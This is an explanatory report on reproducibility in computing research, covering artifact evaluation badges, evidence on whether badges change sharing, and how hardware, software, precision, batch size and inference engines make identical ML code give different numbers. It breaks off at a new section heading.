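The practice comes mainly from software engineering, where the product of research is often a program. In 2011 the organisers of ESEC/FSE, a large conference in that field, invited artifact submissions for all 34 accepted papers, to be judged by a separate committee of 12 people. The committee received 14, and seven met its expectations, Krishnamurthi's *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* reports. Among the authors who wanted to take part but couldn't, one had lost everything in a disk crash and another was waiting for permission from lawyers. Some artifacts failed for trivial reasons,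 such as a student submitting the wrong version, but the committee had disbanded by the time the authors sent corrected ones.

For 29 of the 58 papers discussed in peer review, every reviewer thought an artifact evaluation would have answered important questions. But most conferences still examine artifacts only after accepting the paper.

The database conference SIGMOD introduced "experimental repeatability requirements" in 2008, as D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, but it was ESEC/FSE's 2011 model that spread. Two programming conferences, ECOOP and OOPSLA, adopted it in 2013, and OOPSLA printed a single badge on papers whose artifacts were consistent with the paper, complete, well documented and easy to reuse. Beyer and Winter (2025), in *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results*, criticise combining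 these criteria because a rough prototype may be hard to build on and still be good enough to reproduce a result. ACM's scheme, which reached conferences in 2017, separated the criteria into several badges. By 2023, 20 conferences on software engineering and programming languages had adopted artifact evaluation.

### The five badges

Version 1.1 of ACM's scheme, in force since 2020, has five badges. The first three definitions below follow the *Call for Artifacts Submissions* from ICSE, a software engineering conference that used ACM's wording in 2026.

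| Badge | What someone other than the authors must have seen |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Relevant material in a public archive, with a DOI (a permanent identifier) or a link and another unique identifier. It need not be complete, and nobody has to run it. |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | An inventory and instructions, all relevant components as far as possible, scripts or software that run successfully, and evidence that the authors verified and validated them. |
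| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | Everything required for Functional, with documentation and structure careful enough for others to adapt the artifact to new purposes. |
| Results Reproduced | The paper's main results, obtained by another team partly with the authors' artifacts. |
| Results Replicated | The paper's main results, obtained by another team with artifacts it made itself. |

A paper can earn badges for availability, evaluation and results in any combination, but it should carry only one evaluation badge, either Functional or Reusable. GitHub alone does not normally count as a public archive, because it does not guarantee long-term storage. Beyer and Winter expect an archive to keep its contents for at least ten years.

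Conferences interpret the definitions differently. For the Functional badge, ECOOP requires every experimental claim in the paper to be reproducible through the artifact, while EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, requires only a minimal working example. Security conferences can be more lenient still if a machine learning model is proprietary, letting authors supply a dummy model that performs worse, according to secartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for that field. If training takes weeks, authors can provide a shortened version with less data or fewer epochs, along with the results of the full run. The committee then knows that each stage of the program works, but not that the program produces the published numbers.

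The Reproduced badge has a more basic ambiguity, because it can stand for a separate published study or for a few weeks' work by graduate students, depending on the conference. ACM requires another team to have obtained the main results "in a subsequent study". ICSE takes this literally and gives the badge only to papers from earlier years, whose authors must cite the publication that reproduced their results. At EuroSys and at MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, a successful rerun by the committee is enough. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an unsettled question in software engineering.

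The EuroSys and ACM SIGMOD standards both allow reproduced numbers to differ somewhat from the paper's. In 2021, EuroSys required results consistent with the paper's main claims, within a tolerance, on the same or a comparable set-up (sysartifacts' *Available Badges*). ACM SIGMOD looks for similar behaviour, such as one algorithm still being much faster than another, because exact response times depend on the hardware. This seems a sensible standard for speed, but if a machine learning paper claims an accuracy improvement of half a percentage point, the outcome could depend on how much tolerance the committee allows.

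### One artifact at MLSys 2026

MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* makes artifact evaluation optional for accepted papers, and the outcome does not affect their acceptance.

Authors who take part have until 8 March to submit a short abstract, the paper and an artifact appendix. The abstract describes the artifact, the minimum hardware and software it needs, how it supports the paper, how to validate it and what result to expect. The organisers need this information to find an evaluator with suitable equipment. The appendix contains the instructions and a link to the code on GitHub or a similar site.

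The evaluators are often doctoral students, and MLSys welcomes applicants in their first year. Between 8 March and 8 April, they follow the appendix to check whether they can obtain the artifact, whether it works and whether it reproduces the paper's key results. If the training program crashes, they can anonymously ask the authors for help. They then score the artifact and discuss with the rest of the committee which of the requested badges (Available, Functional and Reproduced) to award.

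The authors learn the decision on 16 April. If the artifact earns at least one badge, they add the badges and the appendix to the final paper, after removing anything confidential. Readers can see from the appendix what the evaluators were given. The conference publishes the paper even if the artifact earns no badge.

The abstract gives the minimum requirements, which may differ from the machine and software used for the published results. Sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for systems conferences, says that authors seeking the Reproduced badge should document the exact environment they used, including the operating system version and any special hardware. They should also give the exact commands for each claim and the approximate time and disk space needed.

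MLSys does not explain who would supply the eight GPUs. At EuroSys, evaluators use their own computers, their university's equipment or a cloud service. If none of these is suitable, they can connect to the authors' machines. D'Elia and colleagues worry that using the authors' machines makes the evaluation less independent. They see the problem most often in machine learning research, where artifacts need powerful GPUs that are expensive to rent. Some institutions also forbid outsiders from connecting to their machines.

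### Lighter and stricter examinations

The Web Conference's *Call for Artifact Badging* offered only the Available badge in 2026. Volunteers checked that an artifact existed, that they could download it and that it had minimal instructions. The organisers called this a "light verification" and said it was not a full assessment of reproducibility. A paper could earn the badge even if its program ran only on its authors' computers.

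Other conferences require authors to submit much of the software environment. ECOOP accepts only a built container image or a virtual machine image, which contains a whole simulated computer. It rejects submissions that provide only a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container image. ICSE requires a container or virtual machine image if the artifact includes or needs non-trivial software. It also warns that an artifact is unlikely to pass if it takes more than 30 minutes to install, because evaluators will not have enough time.

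A container image is more useful to an evaluator than to a reader who wants to know what it contains. The systems guide therefore asks authors who supply a container to include a script that builds it from scratch.

 

The Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS), held in May 2026, used ACM's official badges. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* allows three combinations. It recommends Available, Functional and Reproduced for most software. Datasets, and artifacts that need an environment the authors cannot share, can earn Available and Functional. Authors who cannot publish their software can still earn Functional and Reproduced, so a paper with private code may carry a Reproduced badge.

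### NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the journals

The three largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have no artifact evaluation. D'Elia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this was true of machine learning venues in general, though MLSys and CAIS are exceptions. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS and ICLR encourage authors to submit code and tell reviewers that they are welcome to read it but don't have to. ICML considers whether code is available when it decides on papers, but it also lets reviewers ignore the supplementary files. In practice, reviewers browse the code for details missing from the paper.

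The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has badges for papers with public data, public code or both, and for papers with an independent reproduction. It also publishes reproducibility reports, in which researchers present a public implementation of an earlier paper from the journal and validate its results. The International Conference on Pattern Recognition has offered a reproducibility badge since 2016. Specially appointed reviewers choose the badge's criteria and examine only accepted papers.

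Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a less demanding process for large conferences, in which authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, the model's outputs and the program that calculates the scores. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper and recalculate the scores, and the conference would publish a rating for each check. Five experienced reviewers tried recalculating scores, which took about 5 minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. These checks would catch errors in calculating or copying a score, but they would not show that the outputs came from the model in the paper, since authors could forge the outputs.

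### What readers can infer from a badge

Readers can learn very little from a missing badge, because the authors may not have applied, may have been unable to share their data, or may have failed the evaluation. SIGMOD never publishes failures and tells authors that "there is no downside in submitting your work". This encourages people to take part but hides how often reproduction fails. D'Elia and colleagues report that some systems researchers fear fewer people will work on subjects that are difficult to evaluate, such as new hardware, if readers come to treat badges as a sign of quality.

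A badge also doesn't usually cover the whole paper. At EuroSys, authors list the claims that their artifact supports, and the committee generally tests only some of the experiments. Evaluators have sometimes asked why authors left out a part that seemed important. The reviewers who accepted the paper are best placed to answer, but they have little contact with the artifact committee. D'Elia and colleagues want these reviewers to write down which results the artifact should support.

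Time limits what evaluators can test. In the autumn 2025 round at EuroSys, they had 20 days between artifact submission and the decision. In its guidance for the 2023 computer architecture conference MICRO, cTuning warned that some artifacts could not earn the Reproduced badge because retraining a deep learning model can take weeks or months.

A successful rerun also shows only that one version of the artifact worked. Authors often upload the permanent copy after the evaluation, and D'Elia and colleagues saw several accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying up. Careful evaluators noticed the missing files. The paper keeps its badge even if an intact copy later stops working because software and hardware have changed.

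### Participation and later checks in computer science

Participation has grown since 2011, but it varies by conference. Winter and colleagues report that about 90% of eligible papers at the programming languages conference PLDI had artifacts in 2020. At EuroSys, an average of 58% of accepted papers took part each year between 2021 and 2025, with no clear trend.

EuroSys awarded 161 Available, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced badges in those years. D'Elia and colleagues write in their introduction that around half of accepted papers count as reproducible, but by their own statistics only about 28% received a Reproduced badge. Many authors never applied for that badge, so papers without one did not necessarily fail. Applications fell sharply in 2023, when experiments ran too long, evaluators lacked specialised hardware and authors packaged some artifacts poorly.

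Badges do not seem to bring software engineering researchers more citations. Winter and colleagues studied 3,650 papers from 64 editions of conferences on software engineering and programming languages, and compared citation counts within each edition. They found significant differences at only two editions, where short papers with an artifact but no badge received more citations than short papers without an artifact. Many of the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that machine learning papers with public code received more citations than those without, but this comparison does not test the effect of badges.

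The Available badge is more clearly associated with working links. Among papers for which Winter and colleagues found an artifact link, 0.4% of those with the badge had no working link, compared with 9.7% of those without it. Passing an evaluation made little difference by itself, since about 9% of evaluated artifacts without the Available badge were inaccessible. The badge requires an archive, and links to archives rarely broke, whereas 23% of links to institutions' own websites did. Age explains part of the gap between papers with and without the badge, because the badge did not exist before 2017 and older links have had longer to break.

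In samples of 100 artifacts each, the introductory files of evaluated artifacts also averaged 1,389 words, compared with 645 for unevaluated ones. Developers of evaluated artifacts remained slightly more active after publication. These differences may reflect the kind of team that applies for a badge. Evidence of reuse was mixed. Papers by other teams linked to 48 evaluated artifacts and 40 unevaluated ones, but more papers linked to the unevaluated ones.

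D'Elia and colleagues similarly checked EuroSys artifacts and found nearly all of them still online. One had been removed from the archive Zenodo at the uploader's request. Neither group ran the artifacts again, so their results don't show whether the badged programs still work.

### Data badges in psychology, statistics and medicine

Journals outside computer science offer a better test of whether badges change behaviour, because some introduced them on a known date. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) studied *Psychological Science*, which began offering badges for open data and open research materials in January 2014. An average of 2.5% of its articles reported open data before then and 22.8% afterwards, with the share reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In four psychology journals without badges, the share was 3.3% before January 2014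 and 2.1% after.

Kidwell and colleagues also looked for the data. All 46 articles with a data badge had data at the stated location, and 38 had complete data. Of 18 articles in the same journal that reported data on a website or in an archive but had no badge, 14 had data at the stated location and 7 had complete data. Authors with complete data may simply have been more likely to apply for a badge.

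The comparison journals make a general change in psychology an unlikely explanation for the rise, but they can't rule out other changes at *Psychological Science*, which introduced four further measures in 2014. Hilda Bastian made this criticism, and *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* repeats it. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* reports that the rise also stopped in 2016.

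At the journal *Biostatistics*, badges were associated with a rise of only 7.6 percentage points in data sharing. The estimated rise in code sharing, which matters more for machine learning, was 0.61 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 8).

The trial at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, had the strongest design, because random assignment makes it unlikely that another difference between the groups hid or imitated an effect of badges. The review *Incentivising research data sharing* reports that the offer of a badge did not motivate researchers to share data, and that sharing was low in both groups. Medical researchers may have had reasons not to share that no badge could overcome, such as patients' privacy. The result still weakens the case for expecting other fields to see a rise like the one in psychology. The Center for Open Science, which promotes these badges, answers "Yes"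 to the question of whether they work and cites Kidwell and colleagues. More than 100 journals now offer them.

Researchers have also tested whether they can reproduce published values from badged data. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a reanalysis of 25 articles from *Psychological Science* with open data badges. The researchers reproduced the values in nine articles without help and in six more with help from the original authors. They could not fully reproduce the values in the other ten, even though the original authors helped with seven of them. The main obstacle was unclear reporting of the analysis. The badge certified only that the data were available, so these failures do not mean that the journal awarded it wrongly.

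None of these studies measured the effect of badges at a machine learning conference or reran badged machine learning artifacts. Machine learning also starts from a very different position than psychology did in 2013. About half of the papers accepted by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2024 had usable public code, although those conferences offered no badges for it. An Available badge would therefore have less room to increase sharing, but a Functional or Reproduced badge would require someone outside the research team to run the code, which happens for few of these papers. D'Elia and colleagues would eventually require academic papers to have available, working artifacts to be accepted, but they consider it unrealistic to require reproduction for every paper.

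## Which parts of the runtime environment affect a result?

When an artifact evaluator runs a paper's program on another computer, the code and data stay the same but much of the runtime environment changes. Some changes stop the program with an error. Others let it finish but change its output, which nobody will notice without comparing the new numbers with the old ones.

### From packages to remote services

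Packages are the layer closest to the researchers' own code. The code imports some packages directly, and those need others, called transitive dependencies, which the researchers may never have heard of. If a new version of a package removes a function, code that calls the function crashes. Version conflicts can also stop a program. Fischer, Burk and colleagues (2026), who present a deep learning package for the programming language R in *mlr3torch*, note that two R packages that rely on Python libraries cannot run in the same session if they need conflicting versions. A new default setting, by contrast, causes no error. In 2019 scikit-learn, a popular machine learning package, raised the default number of decision trees in its random forests from 10 to 100, so unchanged code that relied on the default began to train a different model.

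Saving the trained model does not remove this dependence. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) points out that a model file can stay byte-for-byte identical while the packages that load it change. A new package version may not change the model's behaviour, so a version mismatch is only a warning.

Packages rely on compiled numerical libraries to do the arithmetic. On Nvidia's GPUs these include CUDA and cuDNN, a collection of fast routines for neural networks. A machine learning framework works only with certain versions of these libraries. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports that TensorFlow 1.12 needed CUDA 9.0 and TensorFlow 1.14 needed CUDA 10.0. The wrong pairing can keep a program from using the GPU at all. A different but supported version of cuDNN will run, but it may use another algorithm for the same operation and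 round the result differently. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, can also change rounding, because some settings let them rearrange arithmetic for speed.

The operating system and the GPU driver can also affect a result. A container image includes its own libraries but uses the host's driver, so a program built for a recent version of CUDA can fail on a host with an old driver. File order can vary between systems, because Python does not guarantee the order in which it lists the files in a folder. If a script uses the first 80% of the files for training without sorting them, it may divide the data differently on a new machine, even with the same random seed.

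Accelerators are processors suited to the arithmetic used in machine learning, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. A model that fits in the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU may crash on a smaller one. Even if it fits, the program may use different routines for that GPU or divide the work differently. The number of accelerators also affects training, because many scripts set the batch size per GPU. Running such a script on four GPUs instead of eight halves the number of examples in each training step, without any warning.

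Run settings include random seeds, numerical precision, the number of threads, the division of work among processors, and environment variables (values that a program reads from the operating system). PyTorch has a setting that allows only deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. According to PyTorch's guide *Reproducibility* (2026), a program with this setting stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. In TensorFlow 1.14, researchers could exclude nondeterministic cuDNN routines by setting the environment variable TF_CUDNN_DETERMINISTIC to 1. Anyone who reran their code without the variable would have used the nondeterministic routines without seeing an error.

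Finally, some experiments send requests to a model on a company's servers. The program stops working if the company withdraws the model. If the company instead replaces it with an updated or cheaper version under the same name, the program still runs but the answers change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method for detecting such replacements by comparing outputs, but the method relies on an unchanged model giving the same output each time, and hosted models often don't.

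### Why identical code gives different numbers

A container image removes many but not all of these differences. Fischer and colleagues ran the examples in their paper several times on one Linux machine, using the same container image and no GPU, and got identical results each time. On another machine, the same image could give different results for any example that trained a neural network. This happened between an Apple laptop and an ordinary PC, and also between PC processors with different instruction sets, such as AVX2 and the newer AVX-512. The numerical library, LibTorch, selects its routines based on the instructions the processor supports, and these routines do not produce identical numbers.

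The underlying cause is rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216. Just above that, it can represent only even numbers. The computer therefore rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back down to 16,777,216, and the order of the operations changes the answer:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

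Parallel processing changes the order in which a program adds numbers. Suppose a program adds 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and 1 in 32-bit floating point. A single thread working from left to right gets 1, because it loses the first 1 to rounding. If one thread adds the first and third numbers and another adds the second and fourth, they get 0 and 2, which sum to the correct answer, 2. Neither program contains a mistake. Results can also differ between the AVX2 and AVX-512 instruction sets. AVX2 handles eight 32-bit numbers at a time and AVX-512 handles sixteen, so their routines may group the numbers in a long sum differently.

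Lower precision makes results more sensitive to the order in which numbers are added. Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just enough for the final sum to round up to 1.0078. If the program adds them to 1 one at a time, it rounds each sum back down to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), both orders give the same result.

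On the processors that Fischer and colleagues used, the order of operations was the same in every run on a given machine, but on a GPU it can also vary between runs on the same machine. When several GPU threads add to the same location in memory, the additions happen one at a time, in an order the hardware does not guarantee. Pham and colleagues describe two more causes. Several processes may prepare the training data in parallel, so the order of the data can depend on which process finishes first. A framework may also time several cuDNN algorithms at the start of a run and keep the fastest, and a slight delay can change which one it keeps. Training on many machines can also change the order of the additions, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), because the machines may send their updates at different times.

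### How rounding errors grow during training

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. If rounding changes one parameter slightly, the model's next predictions and the next parameter update also change slightly. Over thousands of steps, two runs that began almost identically can end up with very different parameters.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment on pairs of short training runs that used the same seeds and differed only in a slight change to one parameter at the start. The finished models in each pair disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. Changes made later in training had less effect, presumably because they had less time to grow.

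This sensitivity helps explain why nondeterminism in libraries such as cuDNN can make models differ as much as starting each run with new initial parameters, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The size of the first difference may matter little once training has had time to amplify it.

### Why fixing the seed is not enough

Fixing random seeds can keep a model's initial parameters, the order of the examples, and random changes to the training images the same in every run, but it does not control the order in which GPU threads add numbers or the algorithm that cuDNN uses.

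A program may need more than one random seed, because Python, the numerical package NumPy and PyTorch have separate random number generators, and processes that load data in parallel need their own seeds. PyTorch's developers recommend setting all of these seeds, but do not guarantee that doing so will give identical results across PyTorch versions or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU.

Deterministic mode in PyTorch removes more of the variation, if researchers use it correctly. Its milder form warns about nondeterministic operations instead of stopping the program. In that form, some fast routines for attention, a central operation in language models, still use nondeterministic methods during training. If a paper mentions "deterministic mode" without specifying the form, readers can't be sure that training was deterministic.

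With enough care, researchers can often repeat a run exactly on one platform. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites an argument from the US Software Engineering Institute that people overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning, and that careful seeding and less parallel processing can largely control it. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who reproduced seven deep learning models exactly by replaying recorded random values and patching nondeterministic operations. These methods do not help a reader who has a different GPU or a newer framework.

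Making training exactly repeatable can also slow it down. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared deterministic and ordinary training on three types of GPU. On the V100, deterministic training took 1% more GPU time for MobileNet, a small network, and 85% more for the larger VGG-19. The largest slowdown was on the older P100, where a test network with large filters took about seven and a half times as long to train deterministically.

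### Measured effects in image classification

Pham and colleagues made the first large measurement of this variation. They trained six image-classification networks with several combinations of libraries, repeating each combination 16 times. The 2,304 runs took more than six months of GPU time. They fixed every random seed in half of the runs, so differences among those runs came from the software and hardware.

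With identical seeds, libraries and GPU model, accuracy varied most for WideResNet-28-10, a network with 36.5 million parameters. Its 16 trained models ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. Without fixed seeds, the widest range for this network was 2.8 points, so fixing them had not made its accuracy noticeably more consistent. Fixing the seeds did help with the smallest network, LeNet1, where the range shrank from 10.8 points to 0.1.

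These figures are the gaps between the best and worst of 16 runs, for the most variable combination of libraries. The standard deviation for WideResNet-28-10 was 0.7 points, which better describes the variation a researcher should expect from one run. Accuracy on pictures of camels varied by 52.4 points between the same 16 models, but this figure needs even more caution because the test set contained only 21 camels. The worst model recognised 8 and the best 19.

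The environment also affected running time, which several checklists ask authors to report. The network ResNet56 took between 2,986 and 7,324 seconds to reach its best version in runs with the same seeds, so a single reported time could mislead anyone planning to repeat the experiment.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, also found that GPUs caused most of the variation in a similar family of networks. When they fixed the initial parameters and the order of the examples, the standard deviation of the test loss (a measure of error) was still more than 80% of its usual size.

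Pham and colleagues used one machine, while Zhuang and colleagues compared several types of GPU and a TPU, usually training ten models for each condition. They varied the random seeds and the effects of hardware and software separately, then together. Overall accuracy barely changed. They trained five ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with identical seeds but nondeterministic hardware and software. Accuracy averaged 76.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points.

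The individual predictions were much less stable. On average, any two of those five models disagreed on 14.7% of the images. The figure was almost the same, 14.9%, when only the seeds varied. Accuracy stayed steady because the images that one model got wrong and another got right roughly cancelled out.

Results for small groups also varied more between training runs. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network on CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Mitchell and colleagues used in their example model card. Only 0.8% of the training images showed men with the feature that the network had to detect. The share of images with this feature that the network missed varied 4.6 times as much among men as in the whole dataset. Model cards are supposed to report error rates by group, and these can be the numbers that vary most.

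Results varied less on the TPU than on the GPUs because the TPU's design is deterministic. With fixed seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy on the TPU was zero. Changing only the order of the training images still produced different models, even when each batch contained the whole dataset, because the TPU then added the same numbers in a different order.

### Precision, GPUs and batch size in language models

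Most researchers who test a large language model take one that others have trained and run it on benchmark questions. Running a trained model is called inference. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. This method needs no random numbers, so in theory the model should give the same answer each time it gets the same question.

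Yuan and colleagues show how rounding can change a model's answer. In one run, a model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next token and "have" 43.91%. In a different setup, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the program chose "have" instead. The rest of the answer depends on that word, so the two answers can reach different conclusions. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, which gives them more opportunities to diverge.

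Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. They used greedy decoding and the same inference program in every setup, and repeated the experiment at three levels of precision. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits.

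| Model | AIME'24: FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | MATH500: FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The 9.15 points come from a test with 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. For comparison, the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between setups. As in Zhuang and colleagues' image tests, many changes cancelled out in the average.

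Using FP32 almost eliminated the variation. Only 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers then differed between setups. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It was nearly as consistent as FP32 and used 34% less memory.

A shared server processes several users' requests together, so batch size depends on how many people are using the service and is difficult to control. Batch size affects how the server's routines divide up long sums. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies varying batch size as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. It rejects the usual explanation that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, because the routines a language model normally uses to generate text give the same output for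 the same batch. Similarly, according to PyTorch's guide, PyTorch's attention routines are deterministic when a model generates output, though several are not by default during training. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the Thinking Machines article as saying that servers running on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

The remedy is to use batch-invariant routines, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) defines as giving the same output for a request regardless of which other requests share its batch. The AI company Thinking Machines published such routines, and the developers of the inference program SGLang built on them, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Researchers can use these routines on their own servers, but if they rent access to a model, the company providing it decides whether to use them.

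### The choice of inference program

Researchers can run the same downloaded model with many programs, known as inference engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the model, prompts, precision, GPU and container the same, processed one question at a time and used greedy decoding.

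The largest gap between programs was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.5% with the transformers library, within 0.3 points of that with three of the engines, 73.5% with LMDeploy and 61.9% with Ollama. Without Ollama, the gap was about 5 points. On the same problems, the larger Qwen3 30B's scores differed by less than 0.1 points across all six programs.

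Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings, which users can correct, for how engines process token probabilities. A gap as large as Ollama's may come more from these settings than from rounding. Either way, someone trying to reproduce a score needs to know which engine the authors used and how they configured it.

Repeating the test with different seeds would not have revealed the problem. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with 12 seeds, and on three of the four benchmarks most engines gave the same score every time. An author could truthfully report error bars of zero for a score that would drop by 16 points in another engine. NeurIPS asks authors which source of variation their error bars capture, but "random seeds" would be an accurate and not very informative answer here.

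### When the variation changes a conclusion

Comparing models on single runs is riskiest when the margin between them is small. In Pham and colleagues' fixed-seed runs, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% accuracy and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so a team that compared only those two runs would have picked the network with the lower average accuracy.

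That is an extreme case, but a reversal would not be rare. Pham and colleagues report that the difference between the averages was 1.7 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one in nine comparisons of single runs would favour ResNet38. Averaging five runs for each network would reduce the chance of a wrong answer to below 1%.

Pham and colleagues found that only 19.5% of 225 papers that trained and evaluated deep learning systems used several identical runs to measure variation. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause any variation. One paper claimed an improvement of 0.8 percentage points over WideResNet-28-10 without accounting for this variation. The improvement may be real, but it is about the size of the standard deviation between fixed-seed runs of that network.

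Averaging repeated runs also reduces variation between setups for language models. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 with random sampling instead of greedy decoding. In BF16, the standard deviation between setups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs per setup and 0.4 points when they averaged 64.

It cannot correct a consistent shift, such as the one between inference engines. To find out whether a conclusion depends on the engine, researchers have to try another one. Pape and colleagues ranked their models on four benchmarks with each of five engines, and 19 of the 20 rankings matched those from the transformers library. The exception was on a set of 198 science questions, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by five questions with transformers and trailed it by one with LMDeploy. Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better.

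Large differences in accuracy usually remain when the environment changes. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 averaged between 93.32% and 93.34% on a standard image set with each of three GPU types, while a small network averaged about 62%. Confirming that ResNet-18 was better would not require the original GPU. Classifications of individual images are less stable, and a model trained again could classify a particular image differently even on the same GPU.

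## How often does shared research code fail to run?

Rerunning published code can count as a success if the program finishes, if its output matches the published numbers, or if the output supports the paper's conclusion. Researchers have used each of these measures, which is partly why their success rates range from zero to 90%.

### Getting a program to finish

In the best-known early test, published in 2016, Collberg and Proebsting tried to get the code from papers about computer systems working, but did not check the results. Later papers report different success rates for this test. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) gives 32%, while Coakley and colleagues give 48.3% of 601 papers that shared code. The rates probably differ because they allow for different amounts of effort or use different denominators, since 601 may be the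 whole sample, not just the papers with code. By either count, Collberg and Proebsting failed to get working code for more than half of the papers.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites similar findings from outside computer systems. In one study, only 25% of R code files from the research archive Harvard Dataverse ran at the first attempt. Another study found that over 90% of the published Jupyter notebooks it examined, which combine code, text and output in one document, did not document their external dependencies. An undocumented notebook will still run on a computer that happens to have the right packages, so the second figure is not a failure rate.

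Judging code by a first attempt is harsh, because most people who see an error message try to fix the problem. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, watched people do this in 47 sessions. They chose ten methods used in computational social science, such as topic modelling and sentiment analysis, and compared two versions of each: an ordinary repository on GitHub or Hugging Face, and a version on a platform called Methods Hub, with documentation that the team had improved using a checklist. The team first confirmed that all 20 versions ran from start to finish.

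Each participant tried to run one version and could use search engines and ChatGPT. Most had to set up the software themselves, usually in Colab, Google's online notebook service. Ten received an improved version with a ready-made environment on myBinder, which runs repositories online.

| | Ordinary repository, manual set-up | Improved documentation, manual set-up | Improved documentation, ready-made environment |
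|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 18 | 19 | 10 |
| Completed the task | 72% | 84% | 90% |
| Average time | 54.5 minutes | 59.6 minutes | 48.7 minutes |
| Errors per session | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Needed major changes to the code | 56% | 37% | 0% |
| Could compare the output with a reference | 22% | 63% | 20% |

The difference in completion rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), so the errors are better evidence. Problems with the repository, such as missing files and broken dependencies, were significantly rarer with the ready-made environment than in either of the other groups. Improving the documentation alone made no significant difference to how often these problems occurred. The only failure in the ready-made environment occurred because the program needed more memory than myBinder provided.

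These completion rates are probably higher than those for published code in general, because Momeni and colleagues used only methods they knew would run. People could also complete the task and still get the wrong answer. Nobody compared the output with the published claims, and most people in the ready-made environment had no reference output to check against.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) reports a lower rate for 18 artifacts from security research that uses language models to help confirm software vulnerabilities. The only repair allowed for a failed artifact was to install the packages its authors had listed. Ten of the 18 ran to completion. When a usable list existed, the repair took a median of 42 seconds.

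### Matching the published number

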